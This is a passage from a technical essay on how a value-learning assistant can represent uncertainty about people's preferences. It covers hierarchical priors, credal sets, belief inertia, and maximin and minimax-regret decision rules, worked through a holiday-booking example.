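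*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring chatbot that can answer in six styles, such as proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions and then leaves. For every question, the chatbot shows two answers in different styles and the student picks one. The system represents a student's preferences as a list of weights and updates its beliefs about those weights with the Boltzmann rule. It starts with no preference data.

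After n students have finished, the prior for the next one is

λ × broad prior + (1 − λ) × learned prior, with λ at least 20/(20 + n)

The learned prior is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to earlier students' choices. The broad prior allows for students unlike any seen so far. Its weight is at least 50% after 20 students, and this minimum falls to about 5% after 350. Because the system fits the learned prior first and then holds it fixed for the whole session, the method is closer to empirical Bayes than to a full hierarchical model.

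The researchers tested the system on three groups of 350 student sessions, with students and topics they had not used to design it. A score of 0 means the system did no better than showing random pairs of answers, and 100 means it always showed the student's two favourites.

| Method | New hand-written profiles | Combinations of traits | Traits plus personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns about each student alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
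| HierTS, which learns the population's average preferences | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Method of Puech and colleagues | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

On the hand-written profiles, HierTS did worse than learning about each student alone, which suggests that it pulled some students towards an average that did not suit them. HierTS also uses a different method to choose which answers to show, so the prior may not explain the whole gap. In a more controlled comparison that changed only the learned prior, replacing the mixture with one tight cluster around the typical student increased the system's avoidable losses by 9% to 30% on the three groups. In development tests, one cluster with a learned spread did as well as the full mixture. As in the Beta example, the prior needs a suitable spread as well as an accurate average, because the spread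 determines how readily the system responds to a student who differs from the average.

Learning from other people can also do harm. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, losses were 13% higher with the learned prior than with a learner that treated each user separately. Puech and colleagues eliminated this harm by using the learned prior only while it had been predicting completed users' choices better than the separate learner.

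A language model simulated all the students, which is the main reason for caution. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons for the same student profiles. The language model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70% of the time. The researchers also point out that students may not prefer the style that teaches them most. A prior learned from people's choices includes any mistakes those people share.

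### Who supplies the hyperprior?

Hierarchical models can estimate a prior from data. But their hyperparameters also need a prior, as Gelman (2006) notes in *Comment on Article by Browne and Draper*. A designer who cannot justify a prior over reward functions may be no better able to justify a prior over priors, and adding another level leaves the same problem.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson trace this regress objection to David Hume and, in the twentieth century, to statisticians such as Leonard Savage. They reply that even an endless hierarchy can give the original proposition a definite probability. But a designer also needs a reason to trust that probability.

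I. J. Good replied more practically that higher levels tend to matter less, so rough judgements about them are good enough. For example, suppose a designer cannot decide between Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) for the customers, and so gives each a weight. After 8 of 10 customers want quiet, a starting weight of 30% on Beta(1,1) gives a probability of 0.63 that the next customer will too, and a weight of 70% gives 0.71. The gap is much larger between using only Beta(50,50), which gives 0.53, and using only Beta(1,1), which gives 0.75. Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019) include a similar higher level in their statistics lectures, as a distribution over the two parameters of a Beta.

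Good's reply works best when there are many people to learn from. *Hierarchical priors*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, warns that hyperpriors often govern only a few lower-level quantities, which can make results too sensitive to the hyperprior's tails. With only one person, the evidence cannot correct a hyperprior any more than it would correct the average prior.

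Even data from a large population cannot distinguish between rival explanations that predict the same behaviour. If a thousand customers book group tours, the odds that they value company rather than give in to friends can remain exactly as the hyperprior set them. An assistant can use a hierarchical model to learn how people's behaviour varies, but it still needs Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions about which behaviour reflects people's values.

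A designer might also use a language model to set the initial prior. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a language model estimate trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and centred a prior on its answers. They tested this prior on seven datasets of people's choices about things like transport, cars and beer. With no data on a person's own choices, it predicted those choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior did.

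Arcanjo and colleagues also compared the language model's prior with hierarchical models fitted to surveys of different sizes. Its probabilities were about as good as those from a model fitted to 6 to 40 people, so even a small survey can produce a better prior. The language model's prior was also much too narrow. On the dataset used for development, they had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before learning from it was as fast as learning from a prior with a simple fixed spread. Language models may therefore help set the centre of a prior, but designers still need another source for its width.

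### Can a hierarchy replace a set of priors?

Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that hierarchical models can do much of what philosophers want from sets of probabilities, and that they learn better. One example compares a football match between teams you have often seen play and know to be evenly matched with a match between teams you know nothing about. Most people would give each team a 50% chance in either match, and critics complain that a single probability distribution cannot represent this difference in knowledge.

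A hierarchical model can represent second-order uncertainty through the spread of the higher-level distribution. For example, a Beta(1,1) distribution over a coin's probability of heads has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. After 150 heads in 300 tosses, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.03 and it would take far more evidence to change the mean.

Suppose someone keeps every possible Beta prior, without weights, and updates each one separately. After the same 300 tosses, the set still contains a distribution that puts the probability of heads below one in ten billion. This problem is called belief inertia. A hierarchical model avoids it by giving very little weight to priors that predicted the tosses badly.

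The philosopher James Joyce, who defends sets of distributions, objects that a single distribution commits a person to a specific way of learning that the evidence does not support. Lassiter grants that the choice of prior may be arbitrary, but replies that learning requires assumptions, so someone who waits for evidence to justify a prior will never start. Lassiter adds that evolution has presumably given people starting points that work well enough.

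This is a strong reply to anyone who insists on keeping every possible prior, but it is weaker against smaller sets. A designer who keeps only Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) has a range of 0.53 to 0.75 after ten customers and 0.77 to 0.80 after a thousand, so the designer does learn. Lassiter objects that leaving out extreme priors means pretending to know something one doesn't. But choosing one hyperprior also requires assumptions that the evidence does not support, and Lassiter accepts those as necessary for learning.

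The examples also suit hierarchies especially well because a coin's bias and a football team's skill are facts that the higher-level probabilities can describe. Levi's exception for objective chances fits these examples, but it does not cover the two designers who argued from a customer's occupation and age.

For a single decision, the extra information in a hierarchy has no effect on an agent that maximises expected utility, so the agent will accept the same bets on both football matches. Yet many people prefer known odds, as when they bet on red in the urn example. Lassiter concedes that hierarchies with standard decision theory do not straightforwardly explain this preference, but argues that the decision rules proposed for sets have serious problems. Lassiter also limits the argument to individual people's beliefs and does not oppose using sets in robust statistics, where analysts check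 whether their conclusions hold under several priors. The designer of a value learner has a similar reason to check whether a recommendation depends on a prior that nobody can defend.

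## Credal sets: several priors without weights

A credal set lets a designer check a recommendation against several priors without assigning them weights. In the holiday example, the set contains every probability of "quiet" from 0.4 to 0.7.

### Lower and upper expectations

Each distribution p in the set gives an act a its own expected utility, E_p(a). The lower expectation of the act is the smallest of these values, and the upper expectation is the largest:

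lower E(a) = minimum of E_p(a) over all p in the set

upper E(a) = maximum of E_p(a) over all p in the set

The cabin has a lower expectation of 4 and an upper expectation of 7. The tour has 3 and 6, and the hotel has 4.5 for both. Probabilities also have lower and upper values, because the probability of a statement is the expected value of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The lower probabilities of "quiet" and "company" are 0.4 and 0.3, so lower probabilities need not add up to 1. The upper probability of a statement is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

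With two candidate reward functions, the designer only has to check the two ends of the probability range. With three or more, the designer has to check the corners of the credal set, where the lowest and highest expected values occur, and there can be any number of corners.

The lower and upper expectations omit some of the information in the set. Suppose the cabin comes with a free breakfast worth 0.1 to either type of person. The cabin with breakfast has a range of 4.1 to 7.1, which overlaps almost entirely with the plain cabin's range of 4 to 7, but it is better under every distribution. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating such ranges as a full description of a belief. An assistant should compare acts under each distribution before it summarises the results.

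When the agent gets new evidence, it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and discards any that gave the evidence zero probability. Suppose the holiday assistant sees the person choose once between the quiet café and the busy one, with β = 1 as before.

| | Before | After a quiet choice | After a busy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "quiet" | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.20 to 0.46 |
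| Expected utility of the cabin | 4.0 to 7.0 | 6.4 to 8.6 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| Expected utility of the tour | 3.0 to 6.0 | 1.4 to 3.6 | 5.4 to 8.0 |

Here one observation settles the booking. The cabin is best under every distribution in the set after a quiet choice, and the tour is best under every distribution after a busy one. Unlike a hierarchical model, a credal set has no weights to shift, so a prior that predicted the evidence badly stays in the set alongside one that predicted it well.

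### Buying prices and permissible priors

In his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper expectations as prices. The lower expectation is the highest price at which an agent is sure to buy a gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it is sure to sell one. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the person values quiet, and the assistant's lower and upper expectations for it are 0.4 and 0.7. The assistant buys the ticket at any price below 0.4, sells it at any price above 0.7, and does neither in between. With a precise prior of 0.55, it would buy at any price below 0.55 and sell at any price above that.

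In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) explains why the agent must be free to stay out of a bet. Suppose it has to sell whenever it will not buy. It won't buy the "quiet" ticket at 0.45 or a similar "company" ticket at 0.35, so it sells both. It collects 0.80 and pays out 1 whatever the person values, so it is certain to lose 0.20. Walley's theory removes the obligation to sell. An agent's buying prices are then coherent if no combination of bets it accepts is certain to lose and it accepts every combination that is certain to win. This holds exactly when the prices are the lower probabilities of some credal set.

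The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that an agent might accept only the most favourable bets, in which case its prices would reveal little about its beliefs. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replies that people have no reason to believe a number they name only because they are forced to.

Levi interpreted the set differently, as the distributions that the agent has no ground to rule out, each of which gives a permissible ranking of the available acts. He distinguished this from having a definite probability but being unable to report it exactly. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) compares the definite probability to the mass of a marble, which a scale measures imperfectly. It compares Levi's case to the mass of a cloud, which would remain somewhat uncertain even with a perfect scale because the cloud has no sharp edge.

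A designer who offers the range 0.4 to 0.7 may or may not have a definite probability behind it. More careful questioning may find that probability if it exists, but will not help otherwise.

### Where a set over reward functions comes from

One source is the person's own statements. Destercke, in *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, gives the example of someone choosing how to travel to Brussels by two criteria, say, cheapness and comfort. One option scores 0.8 on the first criterion and 0.5 on the second, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. The weight of the first criterion is unknown, but it is 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, and the two weights sum to 1.

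Suppose the traveller is "pretty sure" that the first criterion has more than half the weight, and the designer takes this to mean a probability of at least 0.9. The least favourable distribution for the first option assigns probability 0.9 to a weight of 0.6 and probability 0.1 to a weight of 0.1, which gives the option an expected score of 0.665. The same distribution is the most favourable for the second option, whose expected score is 0.635. The first option is therefore better under every distribution that fits the statement, so the designer doesn't have to pick one.

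Answers can also be wrong. If the system treats each answer as certain and keeps only the models that fit it, one mistaken answer permanently removes the true model. Destercke attaches a degree of confidence to each answer, so a model that conflicts with an answer becomes less plausible but stays available. In 100 simulations where the right degree of confidence was 0.7, treating answers as certain led to worse recommendations as mistakes accumulated. Setting the confidence too low slowed learning only slightly.

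A credal set can be built from several experts' probability distributions. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 1/3 that a person values quiet and 1/3 that the person likes the sea. Another gives 2/3 for each, and both experts consider the two preferences independent. Averaging their distributions gives 1/2 for each preference and 5/18 for both together, which is more than the 1/4 that independence would imply. An assistant using the average would therefore raise its probability that the person values quiet from 0.50 to 0.56 on learning that the person likes the sea, although both experts consider this irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers to argue for keeping experts' distributions separate. However, Levi thought that a credal set should include all mixtures of its members, and the average is one of them.

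Rival models of human choice can also produce a set of probabilities, even from a single prior. Suppose the prior probability of "quiet" is 0.55 and the person picks the quiet café. If the person chooses with β = 1, the probability rises to 0.77, and with β = 3 it rises to 0.96. If a friend made the choice, it stays at 0.55. If the person tends to choose against their own values (β = −1), it falls to 0.31. A designer who can't rule out any of these models has a range of 0.31 to 0.96. If the person had picked the busy café, the range would have been 0.06 to 0.77. The single prior widens into a range whichever café the person picks, an effect called dilation.

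Finally, a designer can draw a region around an estimate. A common form in robust statistics mixes the estimate with an arbitrary distribution q:

(1 − ε) × estimate + ε × q, for every possible q

With an estimate of 0.55 and ε = 0.1, the probability of "quiet" ranges from 0.495 to 0.595. The cabin is best under every distribution in the set as long as ε is below about 0.09. The designer can therefore ask whether the estimate could be off by that much, which may be easier to judge than whether 0.55 is exactly right.

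### The feasible reward set as a special case

A feasible reward set lists the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour and gives them no probabilities. It corresponds to the credal set that contains every distribution over those reward functions. Both give an act a the same worst case:

minimum over all p of Σ_r p(r) × u(a, r) = minimum over all r of u(a, r)

An act's expected utility is an average of its values under the different reward functions, so it cannot be lower than the act's value under the worst one. It equals that value under the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst reward function, and the set includes that distribution. With "quiet" and "company" both feasible and no limits on their probabilities, the cabin and the tour each have a lower expectation of 0, and the hotel has 4.5. Limiting the probability of "quiet" to between 0.4 and 0.7 raises the cabin's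 lower expectation to 4 and the tour's to 3.

A method that optimises for the worst feasible reward function, such as Lazzati and Metelli's, therefore behaves as if it had no information about which candidates are more likely. It can learn only by ruling candidates out, which works when the designer assumes a firm limit on people's mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule with a finite β, every choice has nonzero probability under every reward function, so no choice rules any of them out.

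### Learning from a set of priors

Walley proposed a set of priors that assumes almost nothing at first but can still learn from data. Let p again be the share of the travel agency's customers who want quiet. A Beta prior can be written as Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t is its mean and s is the number of imaginary customers it starts with. Walley's model, the two-category version of the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes s and includes the prior for every t between 0 and 1.

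If h of n customers want quiet, the prior with mean t gives the next customer a probability of

(h + st) / (n + s)

The value approaches its lower bound, h/(n + s), as t approaches 0, as if all the imaginary customers had wanted company. It approaches its upper bound, (h + s)/(n + s), as t approaches 1, as if they had all wanted quiet. With s = 2 and 8 of 10 customers wanting quiet, the bounds are 8/12 ≈ 0.667 and 10/12 ≈ 0.833.

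| Priors in the set | Before any evidence | After 8 of 10 want quiet | After 800 of 1,000 want quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, every t | 0 to 1 | 0.727 to 0.818 | 0.799 to 0.800 |
| s = 2, every t | 0 to 1 | 0.667 to 0.833 | 0.798 to 0.800 |
| s = 10, every t | 0 to 1 | 0.400 to 0.900 | 0.792 to 0.802 |
| Every s and every t | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With s = 2, ten customers are enough to make the cabin the best choice under every prior, because the cabin is then worth at least 6.67 and the tour at most 3.33.

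The model also solves the earlier problem with uniform priors. After the same ten customers, a uniform prior over "quiet" and "company" gives a 0.75 probability that the next customer wants quiet. If the designer splits "company" into "friends" and "strangers", a uniform prior over the three types gives 9/13, or 0.69. Walley's bounds depend only on h, n and s, so they stay at 0.667 and 0.833. Bradley reports a proof that no single prior can be unaffected in this way by how a designer divides up the possibilities.

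The last row of the table shows the belief inertia described earlier. Evidence shifts every prior in that set, but however much the assistant collects, some priors are so strong that it barely shifts them, and their means cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, that leaving out priors with extreme means might restore learning. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it does not. Suppose the designer keeps only means between 0.4 and 0.7 but allows any strength. After 800 of 1,000 customers want quiet, a prior with a mean of 0.4325 and the strength of 20,000 imaginary customers gives 0.45. Similar priors give every other value between 0.4 and 0.7, so the range has not narrowed. Bradley concludes that the stubborn priors are the real problem and that the solution is to put a maximum on the strength, s.

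A different remedy, leaving out extreme priors, works when the assistant is learning which of two types one person is, because each choice multiplies the odds by a known amount. If the set runs from 0.01 to 0.99, five choices of the quiet café at β = 1 raise the lower end to 0.60, and ten raise it above 0.99. A value learner that serves many people may need both remedies, one for its beliefs about the population and one for its beliefs about each person.

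### A system that tries to assume nothing about values

A designer may want to keep every prior to avoid imposing any view of what people value. An assistant built this way would give the cabin the same range, 0 to 10, before it met any customers and after it had met a thousand. If it compared acts by their lower expectations, it would book the hotel for everyone.

Joyce, in a passage that Vallinder quotes, accepts that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view of how the evidence should change one's beliefs. Walley likewise regarded inertia as the natural result of modelling complete ignorance, and recommended priors that are close to ignorance without reaching it. The model with s = 2 is of this kind. It leaves open what any one customer wants but assumes that customers are interchangeable, so each one is evidence about the next.

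Vallinder argues that the problem extends beyond the coin and customer examples. If a set must include every distribution that the evidence does not exclude, the probability of any factual claim ranges from 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically proves or disproves it. Trusting an expert does not narrow this range, because the probability that someone is an expert also ranges from 0 to 1. For a value learner, the same is true of the claim that people are authorities on their own preferences.

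Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a credal set that includes every planner would not narrow even if the person never made a random mistake. A credal set lets a designer avoid choosing a single prior, but excluding any prior from the set still requires normative assumptions.

### Is it rational to have imprecise beliefs?

A designer can use a credal set purely as a check on a recommendation without taking any view on rational belief. Joyce makes a stronger claim, that a person with thin evidence ought to have imprecise beliefs. The argument has three steps:

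1. Beliefs should be as definite as the evidence for them, and no more.
2. Some evidence is too thin to support any one probability over its neighbours.
3. Someone with such evidence should therefore keep all the probabilities that fit it.

Vallinder gives the example of an urn of 100 marbles of unknown colours. Treating all possibilities equally gives black a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. Joyce argues that even a perfect method for choosing between these descriptions would not help, because any exact probability implies information that nobody has.

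The case for credal sets depends largely on the claim that beliefs should match the evidence in this way, and Lyon, who accepts the claim, knows of no argument for or against it. Miriam Schoenfield accepts that people may have imprecise beliefs, but only because their reasoning is limited, and holds that the evidence itself always supports a precise probability. Other critics deny that thin evidence requires a set. They hold that if the evidence allows anything from 0.4 to 0.7, a person may adopt any one of those numbers. Adam Elga objects on practical grounds that someone with imprecise beliefs may turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

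For a designer, the most important objection is that the bounds of a set are as arbitrary as a single number. Someone who cannot justify 0.55 over 0.56 can hardly justify a lower bound of 0.40 over 0.41. Susanna Rinard raises this objection against people who avoid belief inertia by starting from a range narrower than 0 to 1. Representing doubt about the bounds with a set of sets would not solve the problem, because the bounds of that set would need justifying too.

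David Christensen's reply compares a credal set to a map reference for Lake Champlain. The lake has no exact northernmost or southernmost point, but giving two latitudes describes its location far better than giving one. Patrick Maher answers that some beliefs, such as those about intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, are too vague for any pair of bounds to be accurate, and that a single number is simpler to use.

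Lyon tested whether people's rough bounds contain useful information. 350 people forecast 30 events, giving a best guess and a lower and upper bound for each. Giving more weight to the guesses of people with narrower ranges reduced the group's squared error by an average of 7.6%, compared with weighting everyone equally. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses reduced it by only 4.8%. These results are a good reason to ask experts for both a best guess and bounds, but they do not show that a particular bound is right, because the method depends on whose range is narrower and not on exactly where a range ends.

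An assistant's choice can still depend on the exact bounds. When the lower bound on "quiet" is 0.40, the cabin's lower expectation is 4, below the hotel's 4.5. If the designer raises the bound to 0.46, the cabin's lower expectation becomes 4.6, above the hotel's. A single prior has similar tipping points, but the two expectations at least show how close the decision is.

Bradley argues that the maximum on s is not arbitrary if it reflects how much risk of error an agent will accept in order to learn quickly. For example, a designer might require a lower probability of at least 0.6 after 8 of 10 customers want quiet, which limits s to about 3.3. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in constraints on the set as a whole. Bradley points out that a maximum on s is simpler, since a designer can apply it to each prior separately.

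Lyon suggests that someone with no evidence should have no belief for a set to represent, so inertia doesn't arise. But a designer has to give the assistant some starting point, and this proposal doesn't provide one.

Vallinder thinks that defenders of imprecise beliefs have two promising options. They can add weights to the priors in the set, which brings it closer to a hierarchical model, or they can admit that the choice of set is partly subjective. They could then criticise a single prior only for going further beyond the evidence than necessary, not for going beyond it at all. Walley's model with s = 2 goes less far beyond the evidence than the uniform prior Beta(1,1), which is one of its members. But it excludes Beta(50,50), so a designer who chooses it has already decided that evidence from ten customers should outweigh the assistant's starting assumptions.

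## Maximin and minimax regret

A credal set gives each holiday a range of expected utilities, but the assistant has to book one holiday. Maximin and minimax regret both replace the range with a single number, so there is always a best holiday, apart from ties. Both judge a holiday by its worst case in the set, which is its lowest expected utility under maximin and its largest shortfall from the best available holiday under minimax regret.

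### Maximin and the value of hedging

Maximin ranks acts by their lower expectations. In the holiday example, these are 4.5 for the hotel, 4 for the cabin and 3 for the tour, so the assistant books the hotel. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and statisticians, who count losses instead of gains, call it Gamma-minimax. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) explains that it lies between two older rules. It is the same as maximising expected utility if the set contains a single prior, and if the set contains every prior, it is the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems with no known prior.

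In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a standard 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) worked out which assumptions about choice lead to maximin. They began with Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn example of the preference for known odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 in an unknown mix. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of 1/2 for each in both urns. But someone whose probabilities for each colour in the second urn run from 0.3 to 0.7, and who judges bets by their lower expectations, values those bets at 0.3 of the prize and bets on the first urn at 0.5.

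In plain words, the main axioms are:

- A person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Preferences have no sudden jumps, so a small enough change to a mixture of acts does not reverse a strict preference.
- An act that is at least as good in every possible case is at least as good overall.
- If a person prefers one act to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same sure thing does not change the preference.
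- If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The last axiom, uncertainty aversion, favours hedging. Suppose the tour comes with an extra worth 1 to either type of person, so it pays 1 under "quiet" and 11 under "company". Its lower expectation is now 4, the same as the cabin's. A fair coin toss between the two is worth 5.5 to either type, because each option does well where the other does badly. A maximin agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either option. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between the two must assign "quiet" a probability of 0.55. They then value each option at 5.5, so they gain nothing by mixing them.

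The independence axiom of expected utility theory says that mixing two acts with any third act preserves their order, and the fourth axiom weakens this by requiring it only when the third act is a sure thing. Maximin prefers the hotel to the plain cabin by 4.5 to 4. If we mix each half and half with the hotel, which is a sure thing, the hotel still wins by 4.5 to 4.25. If we mix each with the plain tour instead, the cabin mixture is worth 5 and the hotel mixture only 3.75, because the tour hedges the cabin but not the hotel. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the full independence axiom because it ignores this effect. A coin toss between cabin and tour would also beat the hotel, so the hotel is the maximin choice only if the assistant must pick one holiday outright, as the rest of the example assumes.

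Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors such that the person ranks acts by their lower expectations. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. The theorem derives the set from the person's choices, so it does not show that a designer whose evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 should use that whole range.

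### Two ways to measure regret

The regret of an act is how much worse it is than the best act available. The rule of minimising the greatest regret goes back to Leonard Savage, who suggested it in 1951 without endorsing it. With a credal set, one version compares each act with the act that is best under the same prior:

greatest regret of a = maximum over all p in the set of [best expected utility under p − E_p(a)]

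The assistant then chooses the act whose greatest regret is smallest. The greatest regret always occurs at a corner of the set, so only the priors 0.4 and 0.7 need checking. At 0.4, the best act is the tour, worth 6, so the cabin falls short by 2 and the hotel by 1.5. At 0.7, the best act is the cabin, worth 7, so the tour falls short by 4 and the hotel by 2.5. The assistant books the cabin because its greatest regret is 2, compared with 2.5 for the hotel and 4 for the tour.

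Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, instead compare each act with the act that is best in the true state of the world. In the holiday example, that is the best act under the person's true reward function. Someone who knew that function could always book a holiday worth 10, so an act's expected regret is 10 minus its expected utility.

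| Act | Regret against the best act under the same prior, at 0.4 | At 0.7 | Greatest | Regret against the best act under the true reward, at 0.4 | At 0.7 | Greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Group tour | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Hotel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The assistant books the hotel under the second measure. This measure ranks acts as maximin does whenever the best available act has the same value under every reward function, as it does here.

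*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relates the two measures by showing that an act's regret against the truth equals the regret of the best act under the prior plus the act's own shortfall from that best act. At 0.4, the cabin's regret of 6 is the best act's regret of 4 plus a shortfall of 2. The 4 comes from not knowing what this person values, and would remain even if the assistant knew the right prior. This unavoidable part is only 3 at 0.7, so including it gives more weight to 0.4, the prior that is bad for the cabin. A designer worried about a badly chosen prior therefore has a reason to use the first measure, which counts only the shortfall.

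The two measures agree if the set contains every prior, because the greatest regret then occurs under a prior that is certain of one reward function. Both give the hotel 5.5 and the other acts 10. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses minimax regret in this setting, for a machine that knows only bounds on a person's rewards. If the chosen policy has a greatest regret of 5.5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5.5, whatever the true reward function is. Maximin instead guarantees a minimum value, but does not limit how much better another policy might have been.

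Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative because it judges a policy by reward functions under which no other policy would do much better. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same problem in infrastructure planning, where one disaster scenario can determine the decision. Suppose the credal set also includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the person hating travel, in which case the cabin is worth −5, the tour −4.9 and the hotel −5.1. Maximin now selects the tour, which previously came last, because it is worth 0.1 more than the cabin in a case where every trip goes badly. Under this prior the regrets are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the greatest regrets are still 2, 4 and 2.5, and minimax regret still selects the cabin.

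Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three possible decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the greatest regret. Minimising the average cost directly gives 0.325, the lowest possible on this test. The test favours rules that come close to minimising the average cost, since the scenarios have known probabilities, but it shows that minimax regret raises the average cost only slightly when the worst case is no more likely than any other.

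When evidence is still to come, the designer also has to decide when to measure regret. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) distinguishes choosing a whole plan before seeing the evidence from choosing an act afterwards. The two approaches give the same answer with one prior but can differ with a set of priors.

### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Suppose the assistant finds a fourth option, a week at a festival, worth −2 to someone who values quiet and 14 to someone who values company. Its expected utility is 7.6 if the probability that the user values quiet is 0.4, and 2.8 if that probability is 0.7.

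| Act | Regret at 0.4 | Regret at 0.7 | Greatest regret | Greatest regret without the festival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Group tour | 1.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hotel | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Festival | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | – |

The festival's greatest regret is higher than any other option's, so the assistant doesn't book it. But adding the festival raises the best expected utility at 0.4 from 6 to 7.6, which increases the cabin's greatest regret. The assistant therefore switches from the cabin to the hotel, although nothing about the cabin, the hotel or the person has changed. Minimax regret thus violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Maximin satisfies this condition because an act's lower expectation does not depend on what else is available.

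Regret against the truth has the same weakness. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot falls down some stairs and breaks either 1 or 10 of its 1,000 cupcakes. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new ones is worth 0 in either case, and stopping to check is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. Checking has the lowest maximum regret, 4,999, so the robot checks. If it can also take a gamble with twice the stakes of carrying on, the maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot now carries on, even though the added gamble is tied with going back as the worst option, with a maximum regret of 20,000.

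An outsider can exploit this. The hotel's owner could add the festival to the listings just to win the booking. Anderson and Zachary warn of this kind of gaming where a public planner chooses between firms' projects. They also point out that comparing options two at a time can lead in a circle. Suppose there are three candidate reward functions and the set includes every prior:

| Act | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Reward function 3 |
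|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If only A and B are available, A's greatest regret is 1 and B's is 2, so A beats B. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. An assistant that offered the person holidays in pairs could therefore keep changing its recommendation. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that a single preference order cannot describe someone who minimises regret. A full description has to list what the person would choose from each set of options.

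Defenders of minimax regret accept menu dependence but limit it. An added option can change the ranking of the others only if it is the best option in some case, because regret is measured against the best option in each case. A festival worth −2 and 9, for example, would not change the ranking. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and identifies ambiguity in a person's beliefs with violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's axioms and keeps only a limited form of this independence condition.

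In Halpern and Leung's comparison of the axioms, minimax regret satisfies the full independence axiom, provided that one mixes the third act with every option on the menu, because all the regrets then shrink in proportion. Maximin violates that axiom, but its ranking of two acts does not depend on the rest of the menu, whereas minimax regret's can. Expected utility satisfies both conditions but needs a single prior. Menu dependence seems the more serious defect for an assistant that takes its options from a website where sellers can add listings. It matters less where the designer controls the list of options.

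### Choosing a degree of caution

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that also takes account of the best case:

value of a = w × lower expectation + (1 − w) × upper expectation

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is a degree of pessimism, and w = 1 gives maximin. The cabin is worth 7 − 3w, so the assistant books the cabin when w is below about 0.83 and the hotel when w is higher. The tour is always worth 1 less than the cabin. The rule is easy to compute, but it uses only the two extreme priors, and economists have had trouble deriving it from plausible axioms.

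Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the priors. Their model puts a weight μ(k) on each prior k, as a hierarchical model does, but it passes each expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

value of a = Σ_k μ(k) × φ(E_k(a))

If φ is a straight line, the result is ordinary expected utility with the average prior. If φ bends downwards, a loss of expected utility under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the agent dislikes acts whose value depends heavily on which prior is right. In one of their examples, a manager hears different chances of success from several experts and has some idea how credible each one is. The manager may reasonably treat a 20% chance that a given expert is the best informed as softer information than a 20% chance in a lottery.

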